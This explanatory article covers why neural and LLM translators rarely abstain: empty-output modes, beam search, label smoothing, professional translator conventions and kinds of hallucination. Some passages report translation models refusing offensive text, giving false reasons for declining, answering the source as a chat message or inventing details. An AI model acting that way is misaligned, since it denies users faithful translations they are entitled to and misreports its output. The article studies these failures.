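# Machine translation that always answers, and how translation systems can abstain or signal uncertainty

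## How machine translation works, and when no translation is the right result

Machine translation (MT) is the automatic translation of text or speech from a source language into a target language. People use it to read foreign websites, to produce rough drafts for human translators to correct, and to hold conversations through a phone. Google Translate, one of the best-known services, started in 2006 with statistical methods, switched to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Yao (2026), a Google vice president, reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that Google's products translate around a trillion words a month for more than a billion users. The service covers almost 250 languages, or over 60,000 language pairs. People also point phone cameras at menus and signs or speak into microphones, so the input can include blurred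 print and background noise.

Users usually need a translation, but for some inputs an empty result, an error message or a question would serve them better. Abstention means withholding a translation, or a marked part of it, because it is likely to be wrong or because there is nothing to translate. An uncertainty signal is anything that tells the user, or other software, how far to trust a translation. The need for both grows as the output gets more fluent. In *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, the Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) relayed remarks that two specialists had made to the BBC. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, had seen an AI translation turn the Greek letter for "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. She warned that such errors now appear in text that sounds natural. François Yvon, of the French research organisation CNRS, expects the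 real breakthrough only when systems can also signal uncertainty to users.

### From source text to target text

A dedicated translation model is a neural network trained only to translate. An LLM translator is a general large language model instructed to translate. Both are in current use. For example, *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compares translations from NLLB-54.5B, a dedicated model from the No Language Left Behind project, with those from GPT-5 and Gemini.

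Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the sentence "The green witch arrived" to explain how dedicated translation software works. The Spanish should be "Llegó la bruja verde", word for word "arrived the witch green". The software first splits the source into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. Google's 2016 system, for example, split "feud" into "fe" and "ud". Tokens can be as small as single characters, so the software can split random typing into tokens as easily as prose.

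The encoder, the half of the network that reads the source, then turns each source token into a list of numbers that reflects the whole sentence. The decoder, which writes the translation, starts from a marker that means "begin" and uses the encoder's numbers to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the translation. Suppose "llegó" is the most probable. The decoder adds it to the output and computes new probabilities, this time given the source and "llegó". It adds "la", "bruja" and "verde" in the same way. On the fifth pass, the most probable token is the end-of-sentence token, which tells the model to stop writing. If that token is the most probable on the first pass, the translation is empty, and this is the only way a dedicated model can output nothing.

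With x for the source and y₁ to yₘ for the target tokens, including the last one that ends the sentence, the probability of a whole translation is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Choosing the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely sentence. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, "yes" is the most likely first token, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.4 for "ok", but the sequence "ok ok" has a probability of 0.28 and "yes yes" only 0.2. Most dedicated systems therefore use beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step (typically five to ten) and chooses the highest-scoring translation at the end.

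The probabilities come from training on parallel sentences, which are sentences paired with their translations, such as those in the proceedings of the European Parliament. At each position in the human translation, training adjusts the network to make the correct next token more probable. A multilingual model also needs the source and target languages as input. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers supply these with two more special tokens, one given to the encoder for the source language and one given to the decoder for the target language. Either the user picks the source language from a menu or a separate program predicts it. If the choice is wrong, the decoder still generates text.

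Most LLM translators have no separate encoder. The model receives the instruction and source text as a single string and continues it. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) compares three prompts. The simplest puts "English: The green witch arrived" on one line and "Spanish:" on the next, which the model completes. The strictest reads "Translate the following English into Spanish and only output the target text", followed by the source. The model then generates one token at a time, as the decoder does in an encoder-decoder system, until it produces a token that ends the answer. The difference is that a general model can produce an explanation, a question or an apology as well as a translation.

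Language models asked to translate often add explanations or write in the wrong language. Qian and Scherrer ran 12 openly available models on 66,000 sentences from 22 language pairs and used a coarse automatic detector to count outputs with either problem. Replacing the bare labels in the prompt with a strict instruction reduced the share of such outputs from 97% to 3% for Google's gemma-3-27b-it and from 61% to 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. By a rough estimate, an eighth of the unwanted material was off topic, such as a reply that began "I am an AI assistant designed to be helpful". The benchmark that grew out of this work tests whether a program can extract the clean translation from such output. If the model went off topic or wrote in the wrong language, the correct answer is an empty string.

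The strict instruction suits software that expects a translation and nothing else. Read literally, it also forbids a model from noting that half the source is missing. Researchers often use similarly narrow set-ups. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 the same prompt, with no examples or wider context, and asked for a list matching each passage number to an English translation.

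The two kinds of system have also become harder to tell apart. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation model for 1,600 languages. Its developers started with a general model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave it a more multilingual vocabulary and trained it further for translation.

### Inputs that call for something else

The table gives the main kinds of input for which an ordinary translation is the wrong result. The examples are invented.

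| Input | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to translate | "xkq zzrpt 88fj", or a microphone left on in a silent room | Empty result |
| Language wrongly identified | "Burro e marmellata" (Italian for butter and jam) with the source set to Spanish, where "burro" means donkey | Error message that points to the language setting |
| Language not supported | A sentence in a language outside the tool's list | Error message |
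| Language the model barely covers | A Navajo sentence, in a model trained on a small set of Navajo–English pairs | Warning beside the translation, or no translation if a mistake would be costly |
| Damaged or cut-off source | "The green ▒▒▒▒▒ arrived", from a stained page | Translation with a marked gap |
| Meaning depends on missing context | "I am tired" into French, with the speaker's gender unstated | Question back, or both versions |

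The right response depends on what the user will do next. Nobody can use random characters, so an empty result is enough if the output goes to a program. A person may mistake a blank box for a lost connection, so a short notice such as "no speech detected" is better. Part numbers and surnames can look like nonsense and have no translation either, but the reader still needs them, so the system should copy them unchanged.

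In the butter and jam example, the text is fine but the setting is wrong. The user can fix that quickly if the tool points it out. If the language is unsupported, the user can do less, but with a clear message they at least know to look elsewhere. The world has about 7,000 languages, so even a tool that supports 1,600 has to reject most of them.

A language that the model barely covers is harder to handle, because the translation may be good, poor or worthless and the reader usually cannot tell which. The developer also decides what counts as thin support. With the same few thousand Navajo sentences, one company could reasonably leave the language off its menu and another could offer it with a warning.

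Damage to the source also affects the translation of undamaged words. On the stained page from the table, the noun is missing, so the Spanish has to omit the article too, since the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender. The faithful output is "Llegó [illegible] verde", where the gap covers both words. Cutting the sentence off at "The green witch arr" is worse. English puts the verb last here and the Spanish version puts it first, so the decoder has to choose "llegó" (arrived) or some other verb before it writes anything else, with only three letters of the English verb to go on.

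Languages differ in what they specify, so a source text can lack information that the translation needs. Jurafsky and Martin give several examples. Mandarin has separate words for an older brother (gege) and a younger one (didi), but an English text may not say which is meant. French marks gender on adjectives. Spanish, Japanese and Chinese often leave out pronouns that English requires. In their Spanish example, a boss comes upon a book and shows his find to a wandering decoder. Only the first sentence mentions the boss. The second begins with the verb "Mostró", without a pronoun, so a system that translates that sentence alone has to choose between "he" and "she".

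Most systems translate one sentence at a time, which the textbook notes is a simplification, so the missing fact may be in the previous sentence. Giving the model that sentence takes less effort than asking the user. Asking makes sense when the document does not contain the answer and the choice matters, but in a long text even justified questions would soon become tiresome. Showing both versions is a reasonable substitute.

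### What translators and interpreters do

Human translators and interpreters face the same inputs, and their professional bodies have written rules for handling them. These rules describe what practitioners should do, not how often they do it, but they are detailed and have had to work for readers who cannot check the original.

*Best Practices for the Translation of Official and Legal Documents* (2022), from the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT), calls for a translator's note wherever part of the source is illegible or an abbreviation can't be deciphered. The translator may leave out an empty column in a form or write "No entry" or "Left blank" in it. All notes go in square brackets so that the reader can tell the translator's words from the author's.

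The marks are not uniform in meaning. AUSIT's translators put "[sic]" after a spelling mistake in the original. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Handout for Contract Court Interpreters* uses the same mark after a literal translation of an unclear phrase. A reader who knows only one convention could misread the other, and could also misread warning signs invented for a software tool.

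Recordings need more marks because more goes wrong in them. NAJIT's *General Guidelines and Requirements for Transcription Translation in a Legal Setting*, a 2019 position paper from the US association of court interpreters and translators, requires the expert to account for every sound and every long silence. The expert replays hard passages at different speeds and volumes, and marks whatever stays unclear using a key at the front of the transcript. The rule of thumb is an hour of work for each minute of recording. In the sample transcript, a caller tells the man who answers to come quickly to "Nolasveel [PH]", where the mark means that the expert wrote the name as it sounded and hasn't confirmed it. The caller also tells him to bring "Burro", and what follows is marked "[U/I]", for unintelligible. If the expert is unsure whether a voice is male or female, the label is "UV", for unidentifiable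 voice. The expert may consult people who know the case, but the transcript should contain only what the expert can hear.

The conventions for transcribing speech data in MATERIAL, a research program of the US intelligence agency IARPA, make a similar distinction. Transcribers use one tag for a word that nobody can make out and another for a passage in a language they don't understand, and they treat a word that the recording cuts off as a fragment. These separate labels are less simple than a single "unclear" mark, but they preserve the reason, so a later reader knows whether to look for a better recording or for someone who speaks another language.

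Interpreters can ask for clarification when the speaker is in the room. AUSIT's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) requires them to request repetition, rephrasing or explanation if anything is unclear, and to tell everyone present what is happening. The US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) suggests saying "I, the interpreter, did not understand" and then announcing that the interpreter will ask for an explanation. This wording makes clear that the interpreter is not speaking for the patient or the doctor.

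NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision of its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care*, gives more examples of interpreters asking for clarification. An interpreter may ask a doctor to spell the name of an unfamiliar drug. In another example, a doctor at a meeting about a dying patient says "comfort measures only", and the interpreter asks whether that means an end to curative treatment, a move to hospice care or pain relief alone. The interpreter could have produced a fluent translation, but asks because the family might have understood it in any of these three ways.

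Translators of written texts seldom have the author at hand, so they take questions to the client. Under the 2012 AUSIT code, they should use their best efforts to point out ambiguities, factual errors and imprecise terms in the source. The code also treats accepting a job as an implicit declaration of competence. Translators work only in languages for which they are qualified, and those who discover partway through that a job is beyond their competence must tell the client at once and either withdraw or find another acceptable solution. Users may well take a language's inclusion in a translation tool's menu as a similar declaration, but no comparable duty applies to the tool.

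Interpreters can be especially tempted to accept work in a language close to their own. Under the NCIHC draft, interpreters asked to work in a "close enough" language, such as Polish for a Russian interpreter or Portuguese for a Spanish one, should state that the patient needs a qualified interpreter for that language. With an unfamiliar regional variety, the interpreter first asks whether a more skilled colleague is available. The interpreter continues only if nobody is, and warns the participants that requests for clarification may be more frequent, which is the warning in the fourth row of the table.

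### Abstention and content refusal

A system can also decline to translate because of what a text says. An LLM translator might refuse a ransom note that it could have translated accurately. Such a content refusal is not evidence of how accurate the translation would have been. One way to distinguish it from an abstention is to replace the offending content with harmless text in the same language, of the same length and difficulty. The system should then translate the text if it had refused the content, but still withhold a translation if it had abstained. Without this distinction, a count of withheld translations would make a model look careful even if it refused every insult and translated every line of gibberish.

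Codes of conduct for human interpreters and translators leave them little room to refuse content once a job has begun. The rules of the Indiana courts require interpreters to render every spoken statement, even one that seems obscene, rambling or incoherent. The NCIHC draft applies the same principle to rude remarks and opinions the interpreter does not share. AUSIT holds that its members are not responsible for what clients say or write, and tells interpreters to convey obvious untruths just as the speaker presented them. AUSIT members whose beliefs would make it hard to stay impartial can turn down the assignment or offer to withdraw. They do so openly and for the whole job, so the client can look for someone else. Under the NCIHC draft, an interpreter who cannot stay objective and has no replacement must continue with as little bias as possible.

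The Indiana rule also limits abstention. A witness's rambling statement still needs translating, since the court may need to hear that it rambles. Under the AUSIT code, interpreters in court and in psychometric assessments should likewise preserve incoherence, hesitations and unclear statements. A translation tool therefore shouldn't return an empty result just because the source is odd. It can return nothing for random characters, which contain no words to translate, but it should translate a confused patient's sentence and keep the confusion, because a psychiatrist may need it in that form.

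## Why a translation model produces text whatever the input, and why an empty output is not a sign of doubt

An empty output from a dedicated translation model has little to do with doubt, even though it looks like a natural way to decline. The model outputs nothing only when it chooses the end-of-sentence token first. When the source is random characters, nothing in the calculation favours stopping early, so the decoder usually writes words. Yet for many ordinary sentences that a model can translate well, the empty string is its most probable output. Users rarely see these blanks because the usual search methods don't find them.

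### There is always a next token

A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and each of these comes from the same calculation. At each position the decoder computes a vector h, a list of numbers that reflects the source and the words written so far. Every token w in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score, s(w). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

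P(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one, however well or badly the tokens fit. It also removes the overall level of the scores. If every score drops by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same, so they show which token fits best but not whether any token fits well.

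If the network extracts nothing useful from the gibberish "xkq zzrpt 88fj" and gives every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same score, each token has a probability of 1 in 32,000. This includes the end-of-sentence token, so the decoder is no more likely to stop than to write "parliament". Real scores are never exactly equal, so the decoder writes the highest-scoring token. It then has the opening of a sentence to continue, and the source matters less. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) mention Cohen and Beck's related finding that translations from wide beam searches often have an unlikely beginning, after which the rest is almost predetermined.

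The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model assigns some probability to every possible sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible outputs of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, and none of that total is reserved for "this has no translation". Some researchers have replaced the softmax with functions that can assign exact zeros. According to *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), this can rule out the empty string. The probabilities of the remaining outputs still sum to one, so the decoder still produces text.

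An LLM translator uses the same kind of calculation, but its possible outputs include sentences such as "I can't identify this language". It can therefore decline in words if its training has made such a sentence probable for that kind of source text.

### What the training pairs leave out

To teach a dedicated translation model when to abstain, a developer would need training pairs that match untranslatable sources with responses marking them as untranslatable. Parallel corpora don't contain such pairs because they consist of texts that people have translated.

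Training corpora do contain empty translations. In the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) examined the German–English part of Europarl, the corpus of European Parliament proceedings. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million pairs, or some 7,400, have German text but no English. The longest of these German texts runs to 884 characters and explains how member states can contest a majority decision in the Council. It is difficult to read, but a competent translator could translate it. The blank is a fault in the corpus, and a model trained on such pairs would learn to skip sentences more or less at random.

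Developers therefore filter blanks out of the training data. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every pair with an empty source or target. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, applied language identification and length rules, which cut their German–English data from 39 million pairs to 33 million. Such filtering is sensible, but it leaves a German–English model with few training sources in the wrong language, and none paired with an error message. Common ways of scoring translations also favour producing text, since a blank output gets no credit.

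Truncated pairs are harder to catch. In one Europarl pair, the German means "And the lyrics continue:" but the English side is only "And". In another, a line about European aid to Iran after an earthquake is paired with only "(1)". A model trained on such pairs learns that a translation can end far too soon, and Yoshida argues that it could then easily give some probability to ending before the first word.

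### The most probable output is often empty

Beam search only approximates the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that is guaranteed to find it. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search can therefore abandon any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. It starts with the score of an ordinary beam search result for this comparison, then explores one continuation at a time. At every point it tries the end-of-sentence token first, so the empty translation is the first complete one it considers.

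The experiment used a Transformer, the standard network design for translation since 2017, to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. The sentences came from a test set for WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual translation competition. Exact search, which finds the model's most probable output, returned an empty string for 51.8% of them. Choosing the most likely token at each step produced no empty translations, and neither did beam search with ten candidates. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, beam search reached 30.3 and exact search 2.1.

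Beam search had failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and those failures made its output usable. The most probable output was also empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger, carefully tuned Transformer. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the base model's most probable output was almost always empty.

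The empty string is the extreme case of a wider tendency to give high scores to translations that are too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring ones were still only 30% to 50% as long. They concluded that the model failed to account for whether a translation covers the content of its source.

Yoshida repeated the exact search with MarianMT, an openly available Chinese–English model, and found that the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences. Yoshida then searched for the most probable output of a given length. One source sentence was a Chinese headline about a bomb that killed four people at a tourist spot in Thailand. Scores are negative log-probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable output. The empty string scored −7.91, and the best 12-token output, "The bombing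 of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60. Among the 4-, 6-, 8- and 10-token alternatives, only "Four people died" scored higher than this decent translation. Treating the empty output as a sign of doubt would have meant discarding a good result.

The same held for longer sentences. Yoshida randomly selected ten whose top-scoring output was empty and whose human translation was 25 to 35 tokens long. Twelve tokens are too few to translate such sentences, yet the top-scoring 12-token output was grammatical for eight of the ten.

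### Why users see full sentences

Beam search usually discards the empty translation at the very first step. In MarianMT, the end-of-sentence token has a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 as the first token. Common opening words score much higher, so a search that keeps five candidates drops the empty translation. The remaining translations lose probability with each new word, and many end up less probable than the empty one, but it has already been discarded. A search that keeps hundreds of candidates can retain the empty translation past the first step, and its probability then stays fixed while the others' probabilities fall.

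The software could check for an empty output without extra computation, since it already computes the probability of the end-of-sentence token at every step. Yoshida notes that with this check, even a search that keeps only one candidate would return the empty string wherever it is the most probable output. Developers leave the check out because nobody wants empty translations.

Wider searches also produce worse translations when the output is not blank. Stahlberg and colleagues found that translation quality peaked with a beam of four and then fell sharply. Even a beam of 500 missed the most probable output for more than a fifth of the sentences in every language pair. Practitioners therefore keep the beam narrow, which hides the problem.

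The other common remedy is length correction, which in its simplest form divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the Thai example, the 12-token translation then scores −9.60 / 12 = −0.80. The blank stays at −7.91 because it consists of one end-of-sentence token, so the translation now scores much higher. Google's 2016 system divided by a more complex function of the length, and other developers have added a fixed bonus for each word.

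Length correction restores the right length but doesn't make the most probable output the best one. On the roughly half of their test set where they could make the comparison, Stahlberg and Byrne found that dividing by length raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search with ten candidates and no correction still did slightly better, at 37.0. They also object that the correction has no basis in probability theory and often needs retuning when the beam size changes. Shi and colleagues add that rankings in translation competitions depended heavily on how well designers guessed the right length bonus for a hidden test set.

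### Label smoothing and the shared end token

Older statistical systems, the kind Google Translate used before 2016, were unlikely to produce an empty output. Some of them chose how many target words each source word should produce. To output nothing for a 21-word sentence, such a system had to choose zero 21 times, and each zero was improbable. Phrase-based systems stopped only after translating every phrase of the source, and even then their designers needed to add a bonus for each output word to keep translations from being too short. A neural decoder doesn't have to account for every source word or phrase, so it can produce an empty output with a single choice, which is to end the sentence before the first word.

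Still, training should make an empty output very improbable. Shi and colleagues removed all empty targets from their data, so the end-of-sentence token never came first in any training example. They found two reasons why its probability in first position did not fall close to zero.

One is label smoothing, a common training technique that keeps a network from becoming overconfident. Without it, training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1. With the usual setting of 0.1, training pushes that probability towards 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens. The probability lost at each position is small, about five percentage points in these models, but the effect accumulates over a sentence.

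Their worked example is a German sentence with a 20-word English translation. Without smoothing, the translation's average log-probability per token is −0.40, so its total score is about 20 × −0.40 = −8.0, which is higher than the empty string's −8.94. With smoothing, the average falls to −0.51 and the total to about −10.2. The empty string's score falls less, to −9.41, so it now ranks first.

In this example, the outcome depends on length as well as smoothing. At −0.40 per token, a 23-word translation would score −9.2, lower than the empty output, even without smoothing. The table confirms that smoothing explains only part of the problem. It gives the share of empty outputs among 200 test sentences for each direction, with a beam of 512.

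| Translation direction | No smoothing | With smoothing | With smoothing and length-specific end tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 43.0% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| English to German | 42.5% | 52.5% | 2.0% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The last column concerns the other cause, which is that every training sentence ends with the same token, whatever its length. The score of that token is its vector multiplied by the decoder's vector for the current position, and only the decoder's vector changes from one position to the next. Training has to make the score high wherever a sentence may end and low everywhere else, with one fixed token vector for all lengths. As a result, the token gets some probability even at positions where no training sentence ended, including the first. In the German–English model without smoothing, the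 least probable first token scored −27.50. The end-of-sentence token should have been about as improbable, but it scored −8.94.

To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token, up to 512 of them, so a five-word target ended with a different token from a six-word target. The decoder could stop only if it chose the token that matched the current length. The score of an empty output in German–English then fell to −30.7, close to that of the least probable token in the vocabulary, and the share of empty outputs dropped from 52.5% to 2.5%.

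The low figures for Chinese and Japanese fit this account. In those data, source length predicts target length better than in the English–German data, so the model should spread less probability over unusual lengths. The researchers checked this by discarding English–German pairs with uncommon length combinations. Keeping the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length reduced the share of empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping only the most frequent 50% reduced it to 1%.

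These tests are small, and 2.5% of 200 sentences is only five. The new end tokens also didn't fully remove the tendency toward short outputs. With the same very wide beam, the German–English outputs were still only 74% as long as the human translations. But the experiment shows that a design choice unrelated to doubt can change the number of blank outputs by a factor of twenty.

### Many wordings compete with one blank

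Later work focused on the task rather than the training technique. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, which share the probability, while the empty output is a single candidate. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 equally good translations, and the model splits 99.9% of the probability evenly among them and gives the empty output 0.1%. Each translation then has just under 0.01%, so the empty output is about ten times as probable as any single translation, even though nearly all the probability is on good translations.

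Exact search returns an empty output more often for longer sentences, because the model spreads its probability over more good translations. If each half of a long sentence has 10,000 good wordings, the whole has 100 million. For the empty output to remain less probable than the best translation, its probability would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 as the sentence doubled in length. Yoshida found that in MarianMT it fell only from about 10 in 100,000 for short sources to about 9 in 100,000 for long ones.

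Eikema and Aziz measured how widely models spread probability across possible translations. For each test sentence, they drew 1,000 random translations, choosing each token in proportion to its probability. Between English and German, the distinct translations in these samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less training data, they covered less than 1%. For 87% of the Nepali sentences translated into English, all 1,000 samples were different. The empty string appeared at least once for between 3% and 33% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair. In those cases, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. An output can therefore be the most probable one and still be very unlikely. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the fault lies at least partly in searching for the single most probable output.

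If the number of valid wordings matters, tasks with fewer right answers should be less affected. Stahlberg and colleagues tested this with grammar correction, where different people's versions of the same sentence vary less than in translation. They used the same network design for both tasks, without label smoothing. In grammar correction, the most probable output had an average probability of 40%. Beams wider than ten always found it, and quality did not drop as the beam grew. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) found in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* that the empty string was almost never the most probable output for models that produce inflected forms of words, a task with even fewer valid answers.

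Yoshida also concludes that even a perfectly trained model could rank the empty output first. If 0.39% of training pairs (one in 256) have an empty target, as in unfiltered Europarl, a perfect model reproduces that rate. The empty output then ranks first once a sentence has 256 equally likely translations, which takes only eight independent choices between two wordings. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) extends the argument to texts that can vary far more, such as scientific abstracts. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, one faulty training example in a trillion is enough to rank a faulty output first.

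Developers remove empty pairs before training, as Shi and colleagues did, so a perfect model of the filtered data would give the blank no probability. Yoshida accepts that this makes the blanks an error, but finds the error understandable given all the truncated pairs that remain. A person who had seen those pairs would hardly bet $1,000 to win $1 that a test set contained no blanks. The explanations are partly compatible. The shared end token explains how the blank gets a probability of 1 in 10,000 without any examples, which is enough to make it the most probable output because the rest of the probability is spread over many wordings. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, finds the existing explanations incomplete and inconsistent with one another, and argues that the most probable output can be a good translation but shouldn't be expected to be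 one.

### Language models, and the need for a separate signal

Yoshida also ran exact search on three 7-billion-parameter LLMs from 2023, using 1,000 general instructions instead of translation requests. For LLaMA, which was trained only on general text, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The figures were 16.0% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, which are versions of LLaMA trained further on examples in which the assistant always gives a full reply. Here too, the most probable reply was empty mostly when many answers were possible. When asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, Alpaca's most probable reply was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. Its most probable reply was empty when it was asked for a short paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, which is an easier request but can be fulfilled in countless ways.

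These figures describe models trained between about 2018 and 2023, and most come from searches that no translation service runs. The narrow beam search that hides empty outputs is still in use, however. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) describes a beam of five as common practice. The study tested NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tower+, an LLM adapted for translation, with beams of one to seven. For Tower+, widening the beam raised the probability of the output more in languages it does not officially support than in those it does, so a narrow search misses more of the probable outputs in unsupported languages. Hirak and colleagues did not count how many of those outputs were empty.

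Probability and quality also diverge in LLM translators. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) tested TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B from English into four languages. Beam search gave worse translations than picking the best of only ten random samples, until the researchers trained the model to make better translations more probable. Instead of searching for the most probable output, many developers now draw several samples and choose one using an automatic quality measure. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes this method as better than maximising probability. An empty output is unlikely to be chosen because it resembles none of the other samples, but the method still chooses a sample when all of them are bad.

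Outsiders can't run an exact search on the largest commercial models, since it requires the full set of token probabilities at every step. If such a model returns a blank, outsiders can't tell why from the blank alone.

A developer who wants a tool to abstain therefore needs a signal made for that purpose. The probability of an immediate end-of-sentence token is a poor candidate because it depends on how much sentence lengths varied in the training data and on how many end tokens the model has, and no training example linked it to an untranslatable source. A special "no translation" marker, taught with suitable examples, would be a better start. How the software reads the marker still matters, because the marker, like an empty output, has only one wording, while good answers divide their probability among many. Alpaca's training data happened to include the tag "<nooutput>" in 28 of 52,000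 examples, and exact search found that tag to be the most probable reply to 46 of Yoshida's 1,000 instructions.

The same would happen to a marker for declining to translate if it were compared with individual translations. Suppose the marker can only appear as the first token and has a probability of 2% for some sentence. It would rank above 10,000 translations with slightly under 0.01% each, although the model assigns 98% of its probability to translating. The marker should be compared with all translations together, which is easy because its probability at the first step can be compared directly with the total for all other tokens. The developer can then set a threshold for the marker's probability, and the number of ways to word the translation no longer affects the decision.

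## What comes out in place of an error message

A translation model with no way to signal that it is declining outputs other text instead. It may write a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject, repeat one word until it reaches the length limit, or translate well but add a detail that isn't in the source. Researchers call output a hallucination when it contains content that the source does not support. Some also use the word for any output that fails to translate the source, so two published hallucination rates may be based on different definitions.

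### Six kinds of output

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in dedicated translation models. Detached output has nothing to do with the source, even if it reads well, and oscillatory output repeats the same phrases. LLM translators fail in more ways. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists repetition, along with untranslated text, output in the wrong language and invented additions. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation firm Language Weaver, also found models' comments about the task mixed in with the translations.

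| Kind | Source and requested language | Output | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached text | German sentence saying that only rigorous checks can establish something, into English | "blood alone moves the wheel of history", and more in that vein | Raunak and colleagues |
| Repetition | Description of a hotel in a trade centre, into Chinese | A correct translation, then 贸 ("trade") over and over | Wu and colleagues |
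| Untranslated text | "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah", into Chinese | "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah." | Wu and colleagues |
| Wrong language | "Small arms" and two dates, into Japanese | 小型武器 and the dates, which the researchers classed as Chinese | Wu and colleagues |
| Invented addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", into Chinese | A correct translation, except that the speaker now bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site | Wu and colleagues |
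| Comment | "1/3", into Japanese | A note that a fraction needs no translation, followed by a Japanese version anyway | Vasileva and Sim |

Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. A page of 贸 is obviously not a translation, and an English sentence stands out in a Chinese text. The line about blood would puzzle a reader who knew the document was about inspections, but someone who saw only that line and knew no German would have no reason to doubt it. The shopping site is even harder to notice because everything around it is correct.

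The small-arms label is debatable. 小型武器 is also a Japanese term for small arms, and dates are written the same way in Japanese, so the output could pass as a correct translation. Short texts made of names, numbers and shared characters can belong to two languages. Copying can also be correct, as with part numbers. Wu and colleagues told the models judging the outputs to accept unchanged brand names.

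Comments come closest to an error message, but the reason they give can be nonsense. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) tested two GPT models, and one reply stated that since the sentence was in English, there was "no way to translate it to Vietnamese". That looks like an abstention, but the sentence could be translated. Other comments are content refusals. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, a user swears about a file that will not open, and the model apologises and offers to translate a politer version. Software that expects a translation passes the apology on as one. Vasileva and Sim class refusals as detached output, which is reasonable for a company that wants to catch them, but a hallucination count that includes them partly measures how readily a model refuses offensive language.

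An LLM can also respond to the source text as if it were a message from the user. In February 2026, Google Translate's LLM mode sometimes answered a question in the text instead of translating it, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026).

### When the source gives little guidance

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the word "hallucination" to the field. It showed that many common network designs produce hallucinations and that a simple search finds them. The search translates a sentence, inserts one extra token, translates it again and looks for cases where the two translations have almost nothing in common.

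The problem came to public attention in July 2018. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* that Reddit users had noticed Google Translate turning nonsense into ominous English. The technology site Motherboard investigated by typing "dog" 19 times with the source language set to Maori, and got a warning about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag" entered as Somali produced "sons of Gershon" and measurements in cubits, both found in the Old Testament.

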